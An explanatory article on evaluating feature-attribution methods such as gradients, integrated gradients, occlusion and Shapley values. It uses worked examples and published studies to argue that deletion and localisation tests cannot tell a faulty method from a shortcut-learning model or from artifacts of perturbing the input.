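# Why tests of feature-attribution methods cannot separate method error from model error and perturbation artifacts

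## What is a feature attribution, and how is it tested?

A feature attribution is a list of scores that divides the credit for one output of a machine-learning model among the parts of its input. Those parts, called features, can be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. An image classifier returns a label and a probability, for example "goldfish, 0.9", but does not show where in the picture the evidence was. An attribution method takes the same classifier and picture and returns one number per pixel, which software usually draws as a heatmap.

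Developers use these maps to find out why a model made a mistake. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest that a map could also show a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. US law requires creditors who refuse a loan to tell the applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a US bank's proposal to choose those reasons by their attribution scores.

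All of these uses require a map that represents the model accurately. This property is usually called faithfulness, and the definition that Shanklin and colleagues adopt is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does with a particular input. Faithfulness is hard to check because there is no set of perfect scores to compare a map with, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. Researchers instead test maps indirectly, mostly by altering the input and recording what happens to the output. However, Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no test that distinguished a faulty method from a misbehaving model or a side effect of altering the data.

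### Attribution and baseline

Formally, an attribution is defined for a function F that turns an input of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), into a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of one class. An attribution of F(x) relative to a second input x′, the baseline, is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to F(x). Gevaert and colleagues call this vector an attribution map.

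The baseline represents the absence of the features. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause, and Sundararajan and colleagues apply the same comparison to networks. A network has no input that means "no pixel here", so they use a black picture as a stand-in for images and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode each word. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices: the average of the data, a training example, or a blurred copy of the image.

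An attribution in this sense concerns one input and one model. If the model ignores a table column that predicts the outcome well in the data, a faithful attribution gives that column no credit. Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the attribution looks sensible. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, calls an explanation plausible if people find it agreeable and faithful if it picks out the inputs the model relied on most.

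### Four attribution methods

**Gradients.** *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) scores each pixel by how quickly the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly. In a linear model, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the size of each weight measures its pixel's importance. The gradient gives the corresponding weights for a deep network close to the input x. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network and requires no baseline.

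**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues derived this method from a set of axioms. It adds up the gradients at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), and a feature whose value equals its baseline value gets a score of zero. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

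**Occlusion.** Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, that probability fell sharply and the top label became "tennis ball" (a ball was still visible). The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on another heatmap method, describes an occlusion map whose value at each position is the original class score minus the score with that region masked.

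**Shapley values.** This method, which comes from game theory, adds the features one at a time, records how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and averages that change over every possible order of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the average as a sum over all sets S of features that do not contain i:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

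v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Its value depends on what replaces the absent features. Lundberg and Lee use the average prediction over inputs that share the known features, while other versions insert a fixed baseline. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be added in 10,000! orders, so programs use only a sample of these orders.

A small invented model shows how much the four can differ. Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂, with input (1, 0.5) and baseline (0, 0), so F(x) = 0.5.

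| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The gradient ranks x₂ first because a small change in x₂ changes the output more. Occlusion gives each feature the full 0.5 because removing either one makes the product zero. All of these numbers are calculated correctly, but the methods compute different quantities, so deciding which map to trust requires a test.

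### Deletion and insertion

The best-known test comes from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015). It assumes that if an attribution map has found the regions the model relies on, destroying those regions first should make the class score drop quickly.

1. Compute the attribution map for the class that the model predicts, and rank the regions of the image from highest score to lowest.
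2. Replace all the pixels in the top region, a patch of 9 by 9, with random values.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record the score of the same class.
4. Leave that patch destroyed, replace the next region in the ranking, and record the score again. After 100 steps the procedure has replaced 15.7% of the image.
5. Average the drops in score over all steps and all images.
6. Repeat everything with the regions in random order, as a control.

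The result of step 5 is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. With x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k replacements and L for the number of steps, its value for one image is

AOPC = [1 / (L + 1)] × Σₖ [F(x) − F(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L.

Samek and colleagues interpret a large AOPC as meaning that the map ranks the regions to which the classifier is most sensitive first. They ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections and repeated it ten times because the replacement values were random. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, had the largest AOPC on all three. Gradient maps did worse than a random order on SUN397 but, with the same classifier, at first did clearly better than random on MIT Places.

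*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) changed how the test is scored. It set pixels to zero until none remained, plotted the class probability against the fraction removed, and reported the area under the curve. A small area now counts as good, on the reasoning that "the removal of the 'cause' will force the base model to change its decision".

They also added the reverse test, insertion. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels in order of importance, and again measures the area under the probability curve. A larger area is better, because it means the top-ranked pixels were enough to bring the class back early. Their own method, RISE, averages random masks, weighting each by the model's score for the masked image. On ImageNet photographs and the standard network ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. Occlusion with a sliding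 window did worse on both, scoring 0.142 and 0.662.

### A deletion curve worked through

Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph and 0.05 for a fully blanked image. An attribution map divides the difference of 0.85 among five regions of equal size: head 0.40, body 0.25, legs 0.12, grass 0.06, and sky 0.02. The table gives invented probabilities for "dog" as a tester blanks the regions one after another, first from highest attribution to lowest, then in the reverse order.

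| Regions blanked | Highest-ranked first | Lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 (head) | 0.89 (sky) |
| 2 | 0.20 (body) | 0.85 (grass) |
| 3 | 0.10 (legs) | 0.75 (legs) |
| 4 | 0.06 (grass) | 0.45 (body) |
| 5 | 0.05 (sky) | 0.05 (head) |

Each step removes a fifth of the image, so the area under the curve is the sum of five strips of width 0.2, each as high as the average of the probabilities at its two ends. Removing the highest-ranked regions first gives heights of 0.70, 0.35, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.055, which sum to 1.335, so the area is 0.2 × 1.335 = 0.267. Removing them in the opposite order gives an area of 0.683. A map that ranked the sky first and the head last would therefore score far worse on the deletion test than the map above.

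The AOPC is the average drop from 0.90 in the same column. The drops are 0, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.85, so the AOPC is 0.598. The AOPC also equals the starting probability minus the average probability along the curve, so a good map has a high AOPC and a low area under the curve.

The right-hand column, read from the bottom up, is also the insertion curve of the original map: 0.05 with everything blank, 0.45 once the head is back, and 0.75 with head and body. Gevaert and colleagues state the general rule that inserting the k most important features is the same as removing all the others. The rule holds only if both tests use the same filler. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and a blur for insertion. They didn't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so its score hardly falls.

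### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung and colleagues compress the two curves into two subtractions. They start from a rationale r, a set of words offered as the grounds for the model's output. With F again for the probability of the predicted class, x∖r for the text without those words and r alone for the words without the rest of the text,

comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x∖r)

sufficiency = F(x) − F(r)

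High comprehensiveness counts as good because it means that the model loses confidence without the rationale, so the rationale contained what the prediction needed. Low sufficiency also counts as good, because it means that the rationale alone supports nearly the same prediction as the whole text. Either score can be negative, and a negative comprehensiveness means that removing the words made the model more confident. In the dog photograph, if the head and body are the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15.

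An attribution map scores every word but doesn't select a set of them, so the evaluator has to choose a cut-off. One option in *ERASER* is to keep as many top-scored words as human annotators marked on average in the same dataset. The other is to compute both measures for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results, which is a coarser version of the AOPC.

On film reviews, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, had the best averaged comprehensiveness, at 0.187. Gradients scored 0.142 and attention weights (the weights the network uses to combine the words) scored 0.129, compared with 0.058 for random scores. But attention gave the most plausible ranking, since it agreed best with the words that people had marked, at 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

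Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the order of the scores. If the head in the photograph scored 0.80 instead of 0.40, every curve would stay the same. A measure called infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues restate, also uses the sizes of the scores. It alters the input by many random amounts, uses the map to predict each change in the output, and averages the squared errors of those predictions. A map with a low average counts as faithful.

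### Localisation

The localisation test compares the map with a person's drawing. Annotators draw a box around the object in each image, and the tester computes the share of the attribution that falls inside it:

localisation = (sum of aᵢ over the pixels in the box) / (sum of aᵢ over all pixels)

In the dog photograph, a box around the head, body and legs contains 0.77 of the total 0.85, or 91%. A simpler variant, the pointing game, counts a hit if the highest-scored pixel lies inside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE, applied to an older network called VGG16, scores a hit in 87% of cases on the PASCAL VOC images and 51% on MSCOCO.

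Neither variant alters the image or runs the model again, so neither needs a filler for missing pixels. A high score means that the map and the annotator point to the same place. A tester who takes this as a sign of a good map is assuming that the model recognises the object by the object itself. Petsiuk and colleagues state this assumption when they introduce the pointing game, writing that accuracy should be high for a model "that learns to rely on objects".

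## Why can a test score not say what went wrong?

An attribution map that puts little weight inside the annotator's box around the object may be wrong, or it may accurately describe a model that uses the object's surroundings. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (*Gradients of Counterfactuals*, 2016) encountered this problem when they compared integrated gradients with plain gradients on Inception, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

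For the deletion test, they blacked out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels of each photograph, about 10% of the image, in 50 steps. Over 150 random photographs, the score fell further when they ranked the pixels by integrated gradients than by plain gradients. For the box test, they took 100 photographs with human-drawn boxes. On 82 of them, integrated gradients placed a larger share of the attribution inside the box than plain gradients did, and the average difference was 8.4%. Both results favoured their own method, but they added a caveat to each, and their 2017 paper bases its case against testing on those two caveats.

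### Three sources of error

Deleting pixels produces images that may be unlike anything in the training set, such as a photograph with thousands of black pixels. The class score may then fall because the model was never trained on such images, rather than because the deleted pixels carried evidence for the class. Such a fall is called a perturbation artifact.

An object's context can contribute to a prediction. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients credited pixels on a cabbage butterfly and on the leaf it sat on. If the network does use the leaf, the map is right to include it but still loses points on the box test.

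However, their evidence that the network uses the leaf is that same map. The network might instead recognise the butterfly by its wings, and the method might have wrongly attributed the prediction to the leaf. The share of the attribution inside the box would be the same in either case. A tester could black out the leaf and run the network again, but if the score then fell, the black patch might be the cause.

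In the 2017 paper they conclude, with the qualifier "Roughly", that "every empirical evaluation technique we could think of" failed to distinguish between artifacts of altering the data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. They report that they looked for a test that could and found none. They don't prove that every possible test fails, so a new test that did separate the three would not contradict them. In 2016 they had fallen back on inspecting many maps by eye, which they admitted was subjective and prone to cherry-picking. In 2017 they turned to axioms instead.

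### Why there is no correct map to compare with

A tester who had the correct map for each photograph would not need deletion or boxes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "correct". A map can be correct about the process that generates the data, showing the features that determine the label in the world, or correct about the model, showing the features that influence its output, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship.

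The label "cabbage butterfly" does not depend on the leaf the butterfly is sitting on, but a network may still use the leaf to predict the label. The annotator's box marks what determines the label, so an attribution that faithfully shows what determines the network's output may highlight areas outside the box.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to human annotations because the annotation of an image stays the same when the tester swaps in a different model, although the correct attribution map may change. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) says that explanations are especially useful when a model relies on artefacts of the data. In those cases, an accurate map disagrees with the annotation. A mismatch may therefore reveal bad model behaviour, which *Position* (2024),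 a critique of how researchers use explanations, describes as interesting in itself.

We have no correct map of how much each feature matters to the model, because producing one is the very problem attribution methods are meant to solve. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, asks why anyone would call a model a black box, or need an attribution method for it, if people could already extract the true importance of each feature. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point and warns that nobody can tell by looking at a surprising map whether the method failed or correctly exposed a fault in the model.

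*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the correct map for real-world data "fundamentally ill-defined", because nobody knows in advance what the network relies on. But a researcher who builds the data or the model can sometimes know the answer beforehand, which is why both this paper and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use artificial data.

### Two features that always agree

We can separate the three sources of error in a small example. Each photograph in a dataset shows either a butterfly on a leaf or neither. We set o = 1 if the object (the butterfly) is present and b = 1 if the background (the leaf) is present, and 0 otherwise. In this data, o and b are always equal, and the label is 1 when both are 1.

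Sundararajan and colleagues noted in 2016 that when two features frequently occur together, a model can give weight to either or both. At least four models fit this collection perfectly: o, b, o·b, and max(o, b). They have the same outputs on (1, 1) and (0, 0), the only inputs that occur, but differ on (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Suppose an attribution method returns a map for (1, 1) that ranks b first. The deletion test sets b to 0, and the map passes if the score falls.

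| Model | Score at (1, 1) | Score at (0, 0) | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (0, 1) | Fall when b is set to 0 | Map that ranks b first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | fails |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | passes |
| o·b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | passes |
| max(o, b) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | fails |

The two passes have different explanations, and so do the two failures. Model b passes because it uses only the leaf, so the map is right and the fault is in the model, which has learned a shortcut. Model o·b passes because it returns 0 for a butterfly without a leaf, an input that never occurs in the data, and a map that ranked o first would also pass. Model o fails because it ignores the leaf, so the map is wrong. With max(o, b), either feature alone is enough, so removing any one feature leaves the score at 1 and no map can pass.

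In the 2016 paper, Inception labelled a photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but the plain gradient map highlighted mostly pixels to the left of the camera and above it. Either those pixels mattered to the network or the gradients were misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out that area, and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. They found that most of the high-gradient pixels in the altered image still lay outside the camera and concluded that the gradients were at fault.

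In terms of the example, they concluded that the network behaves like model o. But the score would also have stayed high if the network behaved like max(o, b), recognising the camera by either its shape or its surroundings.

Akhavan Rahnama assigns the blame differently in a similar case. A ResNet network identifies a bird in a photograph, and LIME attributes the prediction to the bird's body. When the tester removes the body, the network still predicts a bird, so LIME fails the deletion test. Akhavan Rahnama argues that the model is at fault because its predictions on altered images are unreliable. This argument assumes that LIME's attribution was right. If the network relied on the background, LIME was wrong and the test result was correct.

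One might reply that the tester should simply run more tests, and in the two-feature example this works. The insertion test starts from (0, 0) and restores b first, so the map passes if the score is 1 at (0, 1). That happens only for b and max(o, b). Together, the two tests identify the model:

- b passes both tests.
- o fails both tests.
- o·b passes deletion only.
- max(o, b) passes insertion only.

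Working out what went wrong is much harder with real photographs. A deletion curve over n regions covers only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible combinations, which is 6 of 32 for a photograph with five regions. Blacking out a leaf also does not set b to 0 as the example assumes, because a butterfly in front of a black patch is different from a butterfly on bare soil. A network could behave like model o on every natural photograph and still give a low score when the black patch appears.

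Rawal and colleagues would exclude such inputs from the evaluation. Under their principle of on-manifold evaluation, a map's score should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the data. Their proposed measure, AXE, scores a map by how well its top-ranked features predict the model's output across the dataset.

In the two-feature example, o and b predict the output equally well for all four models. So although the principle removes perturbation artifacts, it would give every map here a perfect score, even one that wrongly ranks b first for model o. Anyone looking for shortcuts also needs to know the model's output at (1, 0), since the next photograph may show a butterfly on bare soil.

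The same choice arises inside the attribution methods. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of Shapley values. When filling in absent features, the interventional version ignores their link to the known features, while the observational version respects it. Suppose half the photographs are (1, 1). For model o, the interventional version gives o a score of ½ and b a score of 0. The observational version gives each feature ¼, because in this collection a leaf always means a butterfly, and it gives those same scores for all four models.

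So whether ¼ for the leaf is a method error depends on what the tester means by "correct". Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the application. A different version performed better in each of their two case studies, on credit risk and biological discovery.

### The same map with opposite test results

In the example, the map ranked one feature first. Shapley values with the baseline (0, 0) divide credit more evenly between o and b, and give the same map for o·b and max(o, b).

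- For o·b, the feature that arrives first adds 0 and the other then adds 1. Each feature arrives first in one of the two orders, so each gets (0 + 1)/2 = ½.
- For max(o, b), the feature that arrives first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each gets (1 + 0)/2 = ½.

The functions o·b and max(o, b) have the same map, which follows the definition exactly and sums to 1, the difference between the scores at (1, 1) and (0, 0). Yet setting b to 0 lowers the score by 1 for o·b and leaves it unchanged for max(o, b). The area under the deletion curve is 0.25 for o·b and 0.75 for max(o, b), the best and worst possible values when the curve starts at 1 and ends at 0.

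A measure that also uses the sizes of the scores, such as infidelity, doesn't help here. The map predicts a fall of ½ when b disappears. The actual fall is 1 or 0, so the squared error is ¼ for both models.

A fifth model, the average (o + b)/2, also fits all the data and gives each feature a Shapley value of ½. Setting b to 0 lowers its score by exactly ½. In a linear model, removing a feature changes the score by the same amount whatever the values of the other features. This is why Sundararajan and colleagues write that unnatural inputs are less of a concern with linear or logistic models.

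Two numbers that must sum to 1 cannot show whether the features work together or can replace each other. The 2016 paper lists this as a limit of all attribution to individual features. It also notes that removing a feature can change the score a lot or a little, depending on which relationship holds.

Even complete knowledge of the model would therefore not settle which map is correct. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of a part as its occlusion score. By this definition, o and b each have an importance of 1 in o·b and 0 in max(o, b). Shapley values give each feature ½ in both models. Someone who knows the formula max(o, b) still has to decide whether "0 each" or "½ each" better describes a model whose score drops from 1 to 0 when both features are removed.

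*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves limits on what a user can infer from an attribution map. Two models can have identical attributions but respond differently to a change in the input, as o·b and max(o, b) do. Conversely, for any two different attribution values, infinitely many pairs of models have those values yet respond identically to the changes of interest. The paper traces the problem to the requirement that attributions sum to a fixed total, and to baselines that lie far from the input. Its proofs don't show that every test must confuse the three sources of error, so they don't prove the 2017 observation.

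### Later versions of the argument

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Network Attributions* that when a heatmap looks wrong to someone who knows the subject, it is impossible to tell whether the "source of error" is the method or the network's poor representations. They cite the 2017 paper for this, but that paper makes a weaker claim. Like the 2017 paper's introduction, they leave out the artifacts caused by altering the data.

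They give no new argument for the word "impossible", which is too strong. If o and b are the only candidate models, removing the leaf distinguishes them, because the score stays the same for one and falls by 1 for the other. The difficulty begins when o·b, max(o, b) and black patches are also possible.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues give an example in which people can disagree about what counts as a method error. For F(a, b) = a × b and the baseline (2, 2), integrated gradients assign a score of about 3.5 to a at the input (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100). The researchers call this misleading because a equals 3 in both cases. But both scores follow from the definition of integrated gradients, so the dispute is about that definition, and no experiment on the model could show that either score is wrong.

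*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds experiments and describes three mistakes in reasoning from tests. Like the 2017 paper, it offers no proof, saying only that a strictly accurate measure "will likely never be found".

One mistake is to treat human annotations as the correct map. Ju and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to choose among four answers to a question about a document, which it did with 65.7% accuracy. They then replaced every question with empty text. The model's answer stayed the same in 64.0% of cases, and in most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1. People normally need the question to choose an answer, so an accurate map for this model could look absurd to an annotator.

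This is better evidence than the butterfly because it doesn't come from an attribution map, but it is still a deletion test. An unchanged answer shows that the model doesn't need the question, just as max(o, b) doesn't need the leaf, but the model may still use the question when it is present.

Ju and colleagues also argue that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. Deleting one word and recording the fall in the model's score gives that word the same attribution as the leave-one-out method, the textual counterpart of occlusion. The test then measures how well two attribution methods agree, and should favour the method that alters the text in the same way as the test.

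Ju and colleagues checked this by comparing three methods on a BERT classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with words to which BERT assigns high probability in that position. HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing the other words with a neutral padding symbol. The table gives each method's AOPC value under three ways of altering the text, and they count a higher value as better in every column.

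| Method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words | Test pads words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. The 2017 paper had mentioned that unnatural inputs could lower the score. Here the classifier and the three methods stay the same, but the top-scoring method still changes, so the way the text is altered can decide a comparison. The experiment covers one dataset and one classifier, and Marg's lead over leave-one-out in the middle column is only 0.013.

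The remaining mistake concerns a test that the 2017 argument does not cover. Some researchers replace a few words with synonyms and consider an attribution method unreliable if its map changes a lot while the prediction stays the same. Ju and colleagues reply that the model may have reached the same prediction from different words, in which case an accurate map should change.

To check this without an attribution method, they built a model in two stages. The first stage selects about 20% of the words in a sentence, and the second classifies the sentence using only those words. They then searched for synonym replacements that changed the selection as much as possible without changing the prediction. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the sentences had a version in which the model selected none of the same words. With 20% replaced, 50.5% did.

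Because the search looked for the largest change, these figures don't measure how often ordinary rewording has this effect, but they do show that an unchanged prediction is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. Ju and colleagues could establish this only because they designed the model so that they knew which words reached the classifier.

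## Is a score drop on altered inputs an artifact or the model's own behaviour?

A correction would be enough to fix the deletion test if a tester could measure how much of a drop in the class score comes from the black patch itself.

### Removing the least important pixels first

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Deep Neural Networks*, estimate how much of the score drop comes from the alteration itself by running the deletion test in both directions, removing the most important pixels first in one run and the least important first in the other. Removing unimportant pixels should reduce a network's accuracy only slightly, so any drop is probably an effect of the alteration.

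They took a trained ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs. For each attribution method, they altered a growing fraction of the pixels, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. F is the area between the original accuracy and the accuracy curve when the most important pixels go first. U is the same area when the least important go first. Each area has two parts:

F = F(information) + F(artifact)

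U = U(information) + U(artifact)

Brocki and Chung assume that losing information never raises accuracy, so the artifact part of U cannot exceed U. If artifacts depended only on the number of altered pixels, U and F would have equal artifact parts, so U would also be an upper limit on the artifact part of F.

However, the pattern of altered pixels may matter too. To allow for this, they altered each photograph using the map of a different, randomly chosen photograph, shifted by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. (Without the shift, the borrowed map would still tend to hit the object, because ImageNet objects are usually near the centre.) A borrowed map's top and bottom pixels carry about the same amount of information, so any remaining difference Δ between the two areas should come from the pattern. The limit is then

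F(artifact) ≤ U + max(Δ, 0)

U comes from squared SmoothGrad, the method with the smallest U. SmoothGrad averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image, and the squared version squares each gradient before averaging. The table gives results for blurred pixels, with all values multiplied by 100.

| Ranking of pixels | F, up to 20% altered | Artifact limit | F, up to 40% altered | Artifact limit |
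|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.8 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 1.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 | 16.8 | 1.0 |
| Random order | 2.1 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 3.0 |

For SmoothGrad, an area of 0.060 over the first 20% of pixels means that accuracy averaged 30 percentage points below its original level. Artifacts explain at most one of those points. For the random order, they could explain 4 of 10.5 points. All four methods still score higher than the random order after subtracting the most that artifacts could explain for each method, but at 40% of pixels the gap between the two versions of SmoothGrad is smaller than the possible error.

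These small shares apply to a strong blur, which Brocki and Chung chose because it gave the smallest U. Accuracy fell faster when they replaced pixels with random noise than with the average colour of the image. They argue that the average colour already removes all the relevant information, so the extra fall under noise must be an artifact. They could not use this argument to compare blur with average colour, because a blurred region may still contain some information.

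One assumption behind the estimate is that a shifted map from another photograph causes the same artifacts as the original map, which may not hold. Brocki and Chung call this a source of uncertainty and cross-check their ranking with a test that masks no pixels. They cut out the smallest rectangle containing the important pixels, enlarge it and run the network on it. This test also ranked all four methods above random and SmoothGrad above plain gradients, although an earlier experiment that retrained the network had found most of them no better than random.

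The other assumption is that removing information never raises the class score. In their follow-up, *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) found that the score can rise when pixels that count against the class are removed. Such a rise would hide part of an artifact and make U too small. The 2022 study ranked pixels by the absolute value of their scores, so the pixels it removed first had scores near zero. This reduces the problem but does not rule it out.

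### Black patches and crossword puzzles

An accuracy curve shows that a network is wrong more often, but not which labels it gives instead. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) examined these labels in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and running a ResNet-50 on the results. In one example, the network labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.

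When half the patches were blacked out at random, the network's predictions across the whole collection shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. If the network had only lost evidence, we would expect it to be less certain or to choose a similar animal. The prediction "crossword puzzle" suggests that it is responding to the grid of black squares. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

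They also measured how closely each new label was related to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new labels were barely related to the original ones.

The ResNet also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. This is weaker evidence than the shift towards mazes and crosswords because, unlike that shift, it relies on a gradient map to identify those patches, and the map could have been wrong.

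A convolutional network such as ResNet slides its filters across a complete image, so a tester has to fill any removed region with something. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, encodes each patch and its position as a token, and processes the tokens as a set, so a tester can leave some out. Jain and colleagues left tokens out of ViT-S, a transformer similar in size to the ResNet. Its predictions stayed spread across the classes, and it often kept the original label. When the flatworm's label did change, it became "sea slug".

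This comparison changes both the network and the way patches are removed. To separate the two, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the transformer. The transformer still showed much less bias than the ResNet, so part of the improvement comes from the architecture. Dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further.

The bias also affected the deletion test. Jain and colleagues tested four sets of maps on each network:

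- LIME maps of the network itself
- LIME maps of a network with the same design but a different random seed
- LIME maps of the other architecture
- random maps

Removing the top-ranked patches changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate whichever of the four sets of maps ranked them. The transformer's predictions changed fastest when its own maps ranked the patches, and next fastest with its twin's maps. Removing patches ranked by the ResNet's maps or the random maps had little effect on the transformer.

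This result seems to conflict with Brocki and Chung's, whose maps beat random ones on a ResNet-50. But they blurred single pixels and used gradient-based maps. LIME works by blacking out patches, so its maps may have been poor before the test began. When Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps of the ResNet with eight different fill colours, the maps agreed with one another barely more than random maps would. The failed test on the ResNet therefore reflects both method error and perturbation artifacts. Retraining the ResNet with half the patches missing put its own maps ahead of the others, but retraining changed both the maps and the test.

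### Why nothing may be ambiguous

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that for a single trained model "there is no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence", because the tester replaced the features and the output changed. They agree that altered inputs are a problem but reject the usual reason, that a tester cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar inputs from that of lost information.

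A model trained on altered inputs might give a different output, but it would be a different model, and its behaviour doesn't show what caused the score drop in this one. By this argument, "crossword puzzle" is the ResNet's own output for a flatworm covered in black squares.

Hase and colleagues still consider the resulting scores misleading. People expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a feature as evidence. On inputs unlike the training data, the output also depends heavily on factors that have little to do with learning, such as the random seed and the model's prior. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and the prior is the set of tendencies that come from the model's design and training settings rather than the data. Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations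 that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. To measure how important a word is, a tester replaces it with BERT's mask token, a symbol that stands for a hidden word. Each input has only one word, so every altered input is the same single mask token. The importance of a word w is then

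F(w) − F(mask)

The mask token never appears in the training data, so the model could not have learned F(mask) from the data.

Suppose that two such models, trained with different seeds, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other 0.90. Measured by the drop in score, the importance of "superb" is 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. The two-feature example has the same problem, because its data don't determine what a model returns for a butterfly without a leaf.

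### Ways of removing a word

If the filler affects the score, some fillers may do less harm than others. Hase and colleagues compared five on two tasks: SNLI, which asks how two sentences are logically related, and SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive. For each task they trained ten BERT models and ten models of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in one of these ways:

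- **Attention mask:** the network ignores the token, and the other tokens keep their positions.
- **Mask token:** the special symbol replaces the token.
- **Slice out:** the tester deletes the token and closes the gap.
- **Zero vector:** zeros replace the numbers that encode the token.
- **Marginalise:** a language model suggests likely replacements, and the tester averages the predictions over them.

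The attention mask and the mask token preserved accuracy best. With BERT on SST-2, the zero vector did up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. With RoBERTa on the same task, slicing words out did up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask.

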